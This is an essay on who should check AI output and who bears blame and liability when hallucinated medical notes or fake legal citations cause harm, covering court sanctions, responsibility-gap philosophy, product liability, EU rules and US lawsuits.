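Patients know whether they smoke or have had an operation, but few could spot a wrong dose or a misreported scan. Easy access to their notes adds a useful safeguard, as long as the clinic doesn't treat a patient's silence as agreement.

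A patient who asks a chatbot for medical advice has no one to review the answer. A disclaimer telling her to consult a doctor leaves her to find one, and she may have turned to the chatbot because she couldn't. Treating her as the reviewer would require her to check the advice using knowledge she didn't have when she asked.

People without lawyers do have a duty to check under the Florida rule, the Fulton County order and the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's notice. This is partly reasonable because a fake case wastes the other side's time whoever cites it, and many people can search a free database such as CanLII, which the board gives as an example of a reliable source. But Florida also requires that authorities be "accurately cited". To check that, a tenant has to understand what a judgment decided, which is often why people hire lawyers.

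Courts can allow for this when they choose a penalty. An unrepresented person who cites a case that doesn't exist might deserve a warning and a chance to correct the filing, but someone who repeats the mistake after that deserves less patience. A person who misreads a real case has usually made an honest mistake. Under the Florida rule, a judge may dismiss the person's case, but doing so for a first mistake would punish them for not having a lawyer.

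The refugee board goes further with personal evidence, forbidding parties to use AI to draft or rewrite a claimant's account of what happened to them, though it allows spelling and grammar tools. This makes sense because an invented detail could make a truthful claimant look like a liar, and a claimant who reads little English or French might not notice it. But the same claimant may have nobody else to help write the account. Parties may use AI translation if they disclose it and a human translator signs a declaration, so people who can't afford a translator benefit less.

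### What makes review work

Links to sources help if people follow them and judge them well. In the dermatology study, doctors who began with a wrong answer switched to the AI's right one 76.9% of the time when they thought at least one source supported it, and 34% of the time when they thought none did. But when the AI was wrong, doctors who began with the right answer kept it in 8 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the AI, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

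These numbers are small, and they don't prove that the links caused the mistakes. Chanda and colleagues had the doctors themselves rate the sources, and a doctor already inclined to accept an answer may also judge its source favorably. Still, a link makes an answer look more trustworthy before anyone has checked it. A link is safer if it opens at the exact passage, so the reader can see whether the passage supports the claim.

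*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research which found that asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. The research also suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. But deciding first does not always work. The dermatologists had all recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and some still gave up correct ones. Deciding first also suits diagnosis better than note-taking, because a doctor who has already written her own note has little need for a scribe.

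Software can direct reviewers to the claims most likely to be wrong. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the 11 claims that a second AI judge had disputed, 3 were wrong (27.3%), compared with 2 of the other 89 (2.2%). These numbers are small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The errors were subtle, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 instead of 170 beats per minute, and a tired reader could easily miss them without a flag.

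*Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested targeted review on a larger scale. An AI model judged when patients had moved from one line of treatment to the next, and clinicians corrected its mistakes. To bring the error rate down to 5%, they had to review 81.9% of cases in random order, 62.2% if they started with those where the model was least confident, and 44.6% with the new selection method. Even the new method left clinicians checking almost half the cases. If reviewers come to trust it, they may stop looking at the cases it doesn't flag.

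For scribes, the most useful change is probably to keep the recording longer and link each line of the note to the audio it came from. A doctor could then play ten seconds to check an allergy instead of searching a ten-minute conversation. In the earlier example, checking three entries this way would take about half a minute per note, or ten minutes a day, leaving 40 of the 50 minutes that the scribe saves. The links would not help with omissions, because a remark missing from the note has no line to link.

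Longer storage is technically possible, since Commure's *Data Retention Policy* says the company keeps audio and transcripts for six years. But a stored recording of a medical conversation can leak, and *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns that it can also create legal exposure for a doctor if it differs from the signed note. A patient might welcome that evidence more than the doctor does. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the audio until the patient has had a real chance to read and dispute the note, which takes more than fourteen days, and to keep it longer only if the patient agrees.

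Recordings also make audits possible. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes using the transcripts scribes already produce for clinical audit. A clinic could compare a random sample of signed notes with the recordings and the original drafts, which would show what reviewers miss as well as what they change. The sample has to be fairly large, because if 1% of signed notes contain a serious error, an audit of 100 notes has a 37% chance of finding none, compared with about 5% for an audit of 300. A clinic can learn little about a scribe from one successful trial note, because the same conversation can produce a different note each time, as Healthcare Dive points out.

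An audit can't help a patient who has already received the wrong treatment, but it can show which checks doctors perform badly. For instance, a hospital that discovered the abbreviation problem could have the software leave abbreviations as written, so doctors wouldn't have to catch wrong expansions.

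## Who should be blamed and who should pay

Even careful reviewers miss some errors, and sometimes a patient is hurt or a client loses a case as a result. The question of who is responsible then has at least four parts: who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who has to answer for it, and who has to pay.

The questions of who should be blamed and who should pay can have different answers. Suppose a patient tells his doctor that he is allergic to penicillin, but an AI scribe writes "no known allergies". The supplier had warned the clinic's director that unclear audio could produce entries like this. To save money, the director had ignored the warning, made staff delete the recordings every evening and cut appointments to eight minutes. The doctor reads the note as carefully as she can in that time and signs it. A year later the patient arrives at a hospital unconscious, gets penicillin and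 nearly dies.

The scribe's false entry caused the injury. The director deserves the blame because he knew about the risk and removed the means of catching the error. The doctor has to answer for the note she signed. The clinic's insurer pays the patient.

In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) review 122 studies and complain that people often treat accountability and liability as interchangeable. The difference matters here because, if the insurer settled the claim quietly and nobody had to explain the false entry, the patient would have his money but the clinic would go on deleting recordings.

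In real cases, responsibility is rarely easy to divide. In January 2026, Mark Kearney, a federal judge in Philadelphia, dealt with a motion containing eight fake citations. They came from a leading legal research tool, according to Mealey's *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (2026). Yen-Yi Anderson, a New York lawyer, had submitted the motion, and Jeffrey Goldin, a local lawyer, had sworn to the court that he would remain responsible for her conduct and filings. Anderson had to pay $4,000, and Goldin had to share his firm's new AI policy with a group of Philadelphia lawyers, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026). The company behind the tool was not a party to the case. The $4,000 went to a legal charity, so it punished Anderson but did not compensate the other side.

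### The responsibility gap

In 2004, long before ChatGPT, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would cause harms for which nobody is responsible. His argument has roughly these steps:

- It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they can foresee and control its behaviour.
- The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine can do this.
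- A learning machine changes its own behaviour, so its manufacturer and operator cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do.
- So it is unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
- Society won't give up such machines, so it has to live with the gap.

*The responsibility gap* makes this claim about legal liability as well as moral blame. The argument is much stronger for blame. It goes too far on liability, because the law already makes people pay for some harms they could not have prevented. For example, an employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake.

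The usual rule for ordinary machines also fits hallucination badly. Under that rule, as *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes it, people hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified, and sometimes the manufacturer when it doesn't. But when a chatbot invents a court case, a developer that warned in its terms that the chatbot can make mistakes can reply that it works as described. A one-line disclaimer would then move responsibility from the developer to the user without making the product any safer.

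One reply to Matthias is that he describes only part of the problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish four gaps:

- In culpability, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In moral accountability, nobody can explain the harm to the people it affected.
- In public accountability, officials can't explain their decisions to the public.
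- In active responsibility, nobody takes on the job of preventing harm in advance.

Matthias's argument concerns the first. The others have different causes, many of them organisational, which an organisation can often remove. If a department deletes the AI summary an officer relied on, it can't explain the refusal to the applicant, but the obstacle is the deletion rather than the unpredictability of AI. Keeping the summary would let the department explain the refusal even if no officer deserved blame.

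Tigard (2021) goes further and denies that there is a gap. On this view, holding people responsible has always involved several practices, not all of which depend on control. We demand explanations, expect people to put things right and ask them to change what they do next. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) classes Tigard's proposal as corrective, forward-looking responsibility. The proposal works well for a false entry in a medical record, because the patient mainly needs somebody to correct it and stop it happening again. But some victims also want someone to be blamed for the original harm, and the proposal doesn't show that anyone deserves blame.

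Hallucination also challenges the premise about foresight. Nobody can predict which note will contain an invented allergy, but everyone who sells or buys scribes can know that some notes will. If one signed note in 1,000 contains a serious error, a clinic that signs 10,000 notes a year has a 99.995% chance of signing at least one such note. For most everyday purposes, this is enough foresight. A driver who knows that his brakes fail once in 1,000 stops can't excuse a crash by saying that he didn't know which stop it would be. Chaturvedi and colleagues conclude from the mathematical work on hallucination that organisations have to govern it rather than wait for it to go away.

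But what people can foresee depends on what they know at the time. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could plausibly say in 2023 that they had not known ChatGPT could invent cases. By February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas would not accept this from a lawyer who said he was new to the tool. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.*, Judge Julie Robinson wrote that a reasonably competent lawyer should know of the "pronounced, well-publicized risks". A new type of error could still surprise everyone, and the first people it harms may have nobody to blame.

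A better argument for a small gap is that foreseeing some harm doesn't make a person culpable if running the risk was reasonable. A health service that vaccinates a million people knows that a few will have severe reactions, but we don't blame it for those reactions if the vaccine prevents far more illness. If a scribe had clear benefits and a clinic took every sensible precaution, a patient harmed by a false entry might be in the same position as those few. Nobody would be to blame, but it would still be unfair for the patient to bear the whole loss, which is an argument for compensating people without proof of fault.

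### Many hands

When many people contribute to an error in different ways, it is often hard to say who is morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after failures in its software, its safety design and the handling of early complaints. She added that people who think bugs are inevitable stop expecting anyone to answer for them. People who excuse fabricated AI output by saying that "all models hallucinate" make the same mistake.

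*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap is just this older problem, or else a question about whether groups can be responsible as groups. The false citations in Hannah Payne's case fit that description. Deborah Leslie drafted the order with AI, the district attorney's office submitted it, and a judge signed it. Each of them could have looked up the cases.

The Georgia justices disagreed about admonishing the district attorney's office. The dissenters defended the district attorney, who had disciplined Leslie and sent the court a letter of apology. Land replied for the majority that the court had admonished the office, not the district attorney personally, so the two sides were partly answering different questions. The dissenters make a good case that the district attorney did not deserve personal blame. But an office can be at fault even if its head is not, for example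 because it has no rule on checking AI output. In her letter, the district attorney promised to expand her policies "to specifically address" AI, which suggests that they had not done so before.

The court gave the judge's part much less attention. It encouraged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully and said its sanctions would not affect any proceedings before the state's judicial conduct commission.

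Lawyers who sign a brief together raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-generated authorities. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them and spared the third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. This result makes sense if answering for a brief is separate from being blamed for it, and the local lawyer had to answer for this one but deserved less blame than the people who wrote it.

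The Kansas ruling sets out this reasoning in more detail. Five lawyers signed two briefs containing invented cases and quotations, and only one of them, Sandeep Seth, had used ChatGPT. Robinson held that all five had broken the rule, because a lawyer who signs a brief has a duty to check it and can't delegate that duty. She then set the penalties by relative fault. Seth paid $5,000 and lost his permission to appear in the case. Two senior lawyers who had not read the briefs paid $3,000 each. She did not penalize the most junior lawyer, whose superiors had not asked him to check Seth's work.

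This is a good answer to the problem of many hands. Responsibility is not a fixed quantity that shrinks as more people share it, so five people can each fail completely in the same duty. Their penalties can still differ. But courts disagree about how much a local lawyer should pay for a colleague's fabrications:

| Court | The local lawyer's part | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware, November 2026 | Received the brief at the last minute | No fine |
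| Pennsylvania, January 2026 | Had sworn to answer for the other lawyer's filings | Had to share his firm's AI policy |
| Kansas, February 2026 | Read the briefs on the day they were due but did not check citations | $1,000 fine |
| Oregon, March 2026 | Did not meaningfully supervise the other lawyer | $14,205.66 |

The Oregon figure comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, where the judge set it at 15% of the defendants' claim, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *$14K Sanction for Local Counsel's Not Meaningfully Supervising Out-of-Jurisdiction Counsel* (2026). Some of the spread therefore reflects how much the other side had spent rather than how badly the lawyer behaved. Robinson also considered remorse, giving the local lawyer in Kansas credit for admitting his failure and volunteering to stop sponsoring outside lawyers for a year.

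Courts also differ on whether to penalise a lawyer's firm. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, the rules make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations except in exceptional circumstances. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, ordered both the lawyer Richard Rollo and his firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, to explain why she should not sanction them for invented quotations and statements of law. Rollo had chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its pilot of the AI tool he used, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. In November Will fined him $2,500 but did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes another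 case, in which the lawyer and the firm both received a public reprimand and had to pay more than $47,000 in fees.

### What a harmed patient has to prove

Sanctions deal with misconduct in court. A patient who wants compensation usually has to sue, and liability rules determine what he has to prove.

To win in negligence, the patient with the penicillin allergy has to show that somebody owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person in their position, and caused his injury by doing so. He could probably prove causation, because he would not have had the reaction without the drug. He might still lose against the doctor if most doctors would have missed the entry too. He would have a better case against the clinic, provided he could get the supplier's warning.

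Causation can defeat even a strong claim. Suppose instead that a scribe invents an aspirin allergy, as one did in a test by Fox and colleagues, and a hospital withholds aspirin from a patient who then dies of a heart attack. In a large trial published in 1988, 11.8% of heart attack patients without aspirin died within five weeks, compared with 9.4% of those who received it. So the chance that aspirin would have saved a patient who died without it is

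(11.8 − 9.4) / 11.8 ≈ 20%

In a court that requires proof on the balance of probabilities, the family would have to show a more than 50% chance that the error caused the death, so they would lose however careless the hospital had been. Some American states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival instead. Without such a rule, nobody pays for a type of error that would kill about one extra patient in every 42 it affected.

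Strict product liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the patient still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American law generally recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. The third kind is an inadequate warning.

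If a hallucination counts as a manufacturing defect, like a cracked bottle, the developer pays for every injury it causes, however good the scribe is on average. If it counts as a design defect, a single false sentence proves little, because every language model produces some, and the patient would need evidence that another design would have avoided it. The best evidence might be a comparison like the study of Whisper, in which five competing speech-recognition systems produced no comparable hallucinations on recordings where Whisper had failed. But an injured patient is unlikely to have such a study, and the product may have changed by the time anyone runs one, since developers update their models and deployers change the instructions and documents the models use.

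Injured people can get compensation from a no-fault scheme without proving that anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates people for injuries caused by medical treatment and, in return, bars most lawsuits for damages. A patient still has to show that the treatment caused the injury, so the aspirin case could remain difficult.

| | Negligence | Strict product liability | No-fault scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
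| What the patient must prove | Carelessness, causation and injury | A defect, causation and injury | Causation and an injury the scheme covers |
| Who has a reason to prevent errors | Doctors and clinics, and developers if a patient can prove their carelessness | Developers | Few people, unless contributions rise with the error rate |
| Who insures | Doctors' and hospitals' insurers | Developers' insurers | The public, or everyone who pays a levy |

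A levy on AI notes could pay for such a scheme and encourage prevention. To use invented figures, if one note in 100,000 led to an injury and the average payment was $200,000, the levy would be $2 per note. The levy on a scribe that caused injuries half as often would be $1 per note, so its developer could charge less than its competitors. Setting the levy this way would require measuring injuries for each product, which nobody does now.

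AI is especially hard to insure because one model's errors can affect all its customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics and each has a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the risks are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims, and rarely more than 20. If all the clinics use the same model and any failure affects all of them, the average is still ten, but there is a 1% chance of 1,000 claims at once, so the insurer would need far more capital. In 2025 some American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from certain business policies.

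### The European Union's rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a developer can be strictly liable for a death or injury that a defective AI system causes. The developer can also be liable for a defect that arises from a later update under its control.

The directive makes proof easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect and a causal link are likely. However, a developer can usually escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence is unlikely to work for hallucination in general, which is well known, but it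 might work for an entirely new kind of error.

The directive may not cover false text. Its preamble says that information is not a product and excludes the content of digital files. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old directive on an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also just information. The patient could answer that a scribe's whole function is to produce an accurate note, whereas a newspaper merely carries advice. The patient's argument seems stronger for a scribe than for a general chatbot, but courts have not yet decided the question.

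The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or personal data files. Someone who loses a lawsuit or a residence permit because of an invented fact can't use the directive to recover lost earnings.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people who sue for negligence, including over discrimination. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission saw no prospect of agreement, so it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and later did. Claims against a careless hospital or agency therefore still depend on each country's own law.

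The EU's AI Act sets safety duties for high-risk systems, including some that help judges research the law or officials examine residence applications. Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and member states agreed on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The delay also affects compensation, because under the Product Liability Directive a court presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. Until the AI Act's duties apply, patients can't use a breach of them to get this presumption.

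### American lawsuits and settlements

American cases so far give patients little guidance, because the best-known claims over AI output concern defamation, privacy or advertising more than malpractice.

*Walters v. OpenAI* arose after ChatGPT told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement in a lawsuit that in fact had nothing to do with him. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon established that the claim was false and never published it. The court also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent or that Walters had suffered any loss. The ruling shows how much a disclaimer can help a developer when the reader is sceptical and nobody is hurt. It is less informative about cases where a patient is harmed and never saw the disclaimer because a doctor was using the software.

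The same month, a federal judge in Florida was more open to claims against developers. The mother of a teenager who died by suicide had sued the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot app. The judge allowed product liability claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective. A patient harmed by false medical text would face the same question of whether the fault was in the design or the words.

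Two other lawsuits are closer to this subject, but they contain only allegations. In November 2025 a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, alleging that it used an AI scribe to record consultations without consent and that the notes falsely said patients had agreed. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in Chicago, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as an unlicensed lawyer for a woman who kept trying to reopen a claim she had settled. If Nippon Life won, a developer would have to pay for the burden that invented law puts on the other side. At present, it is mostly lawyers and people representing themselves who have to pay.

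Regulators can act before anyone is injured. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarised patients' records for at least four large hospitals in the state. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general said was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figures it advertises.

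Such a rate is very hard to establish. Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000. At Davis, doctors found significant errors in 5.3% of the drafts they rated, or 5,300 per 100,000. The definitions and products differ, but the gap is large enough that a buyer should ask how the lower rate was measured. The settlement gave hospitals better information but did not compensate patients.

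### How jurors might see it

Most malpractice claims settle, and the settlement depends partly on what both sides expect a jury to do. Researchers have studied how juries might decide by having volunteers read an invented case and act as jurors.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave about 2,000 American adults a case in which a doctor chose a drug dose after getting AI advice, and the patient was harmed. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not similarly improve their judgement of the doctor.

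Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told participants about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, about 73% when an AI had detected the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. When the AI had detected the bleed but participants were told how often it raised false alarms, about 49% sided with the patient.

These results could discourage safeguards that help patients. If a doctor ignores software that flags a doubtful line in a note, a jury has a reason to blame her, so some doctors may prefer software without flags. This effect should be weaker if lawyers can tell the jury how many flags were false alarms. But both experiments tested advice about treatment or diagnosis, not notes. Jurors may be more forgiving of a doctor who missed an invented sentence in a note, or they may be less forgiving because she was in the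 room with the patient.

People also blame the software itself. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) examined AI-assisted bail decisions and found that participants blamed an AI system about as much as a person for the same decision, but assigned more responsibility for the future to the person. Software has no money and can't apologise, so when jurors blame it, the victim benefits only if a company is held responsible.

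### When a court or agency makes the error

A person harmed by invented law in a ruling usually can't get money from the judge. American judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, and prosecutors have it for their work as advocates in court. Judges are immune because they might decide cases to protect themselves if every losing party could sue them. Payne can therefore get a new ruling, but almost certainly no compensation for the months she lost.

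Her remedy depended on the justices noticing the false cases on appeal. If nobody notices until it is too late to appeal, a party to a federal civil case can ask the judge to reopen it because of a mistake, but only within a year. Anyone can also complain about a federal judge's conduct, which can lead to a reprimand but doesn't change the ruling.

Government lawyers can face discipline. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense*, where a brief contained fabricated authority, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina (2026) held that a lawyer is responsible for the authorities he presents "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief". According to Brinsa, the Justice Department's misconduct office found that a federal prosecutor had knowingly misled a court by blaming invented quotations on a draft filed in error. The office referred him for possible discipline.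 Discipline may deter other lawyers, but it does nothing for the disciplined lawyer's opponents.

The usual remedy for a bad agency decision is a new decision. Kémy Adé persuaded Canada's immigration department to reconsider hers. An applicant who can't do that has 15 days to ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge a decision made in Canada. If she wins, a different officer reconsiders the application, but she normally has to pay her own lawyer. In the United States, the law that allows people to sue the federal government for negligence excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, which could block many claims over false statements in a file. People can sometimes sue an official personally. Bureau of AI notes that in November 2026 a judge let a Nebraska man's lawsuit proceed against a Kentucky detective whom he accuses of arresting him based solely on AI facial recognition.

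When errors affect many people, governments sometimes set up a compensation scheme. Britain did this after prosecutors used false shortfalls reported by Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, to convict hundreds of people who ran post offices. Horizon was not AI, but the courts trusted its records over the word of the accused. Parliament overturned most of the convictions in 2024, many years after the first complaints, and taxpayers have paid most of the compensation. Governments are unlikely to set up a scheme for one person with a false sentence in her file. Agencies should therefore at least pay the legal costs of people who prove that an AI summary was wrong, which would cost little if such errors are as rare as agencies believe.

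### The case for each party

There is a strong case that professionals should bear most of the burden where checking is easy. They choose whether to rely on the output, they owe a duty to the client or patient, and they are often the last people who can stop the error. A lawyer can look up a citation in five minutes, while the developer doesn't know which brief it will appear in. If the lawyer could pass half the cost of a fake case on to the developer, he would have less reason to look it up. This argument is convincing for citations, but much weaker for a remark in a consultation whose recording no longer exists.

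The argument for holding deployers responsible is that they control the conditions of review. A hospital chooses the scribe, sets the length of appointments, decides how long to keep recordings and can spot a pattern across thousands of notes. It can also insure itself, and an injured patient knows where to find it. Liability would change what it buys. Ontario gave accuracy 4% of the points when it approved scribes, a weighting that would be hard to defend if the buyer had to pay for the errors. Banning AI is not enough to meet this responsibility. One of the law firms in the Kansas case had a ban, but its lawyers still signed a brief that an outside colleague had written with ChatGPT. Robinson ordered the firm's managing member to introduce procedures for checking citations.

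Deployers differ in how well they can test a tool, though. A large hospital group can test an AI scribe, but a doctor who works alone has to rely almost entirely on the supplier's claims.

Developers can prevent errors that nobody else would notice. Suppose a fault in an AI scribe injures one patient per million notes, and doctors use the scribe for 50 million notes a year. The fault would injure 50 people a year, but a clinic that writes 20,000 notes a year would see one such injury every 50 years on average. No clinic would have a reason to demand a fix, and only the developer could fix the fault for everybody. Developers also decide how readily a model guesses when it is unsure, and they profit from every customer. When a patient asks a chatbot for advice directly, no professional or deployer shares the responsibility.

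The main objection to making developers pay is that they can't control how people use a general-purpose model. If they had to pay for every injury, they might raise prices or refuse to answer medical questions, and people who have no doctor would lose most. Liability for defects is easier to defend than liability for every false sentence, especially where the developer advertised more accuracy than the product delivers.

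*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) proposes sharing responsibility among the parties. That is reasonable as long as the patient doesn't have to work out the shares. A court or a statute could make the hospital pay him in full and let it recover part of the money from the developer if the scribe was defective, or from a doctor who signed the note without reading it. To recover anything, hospitals would need to keep the recordings and the software's version history. They would also have to refuse contracts in which the supplier disclaims all liability, which a large hospital group can do more easily than a small clinic.
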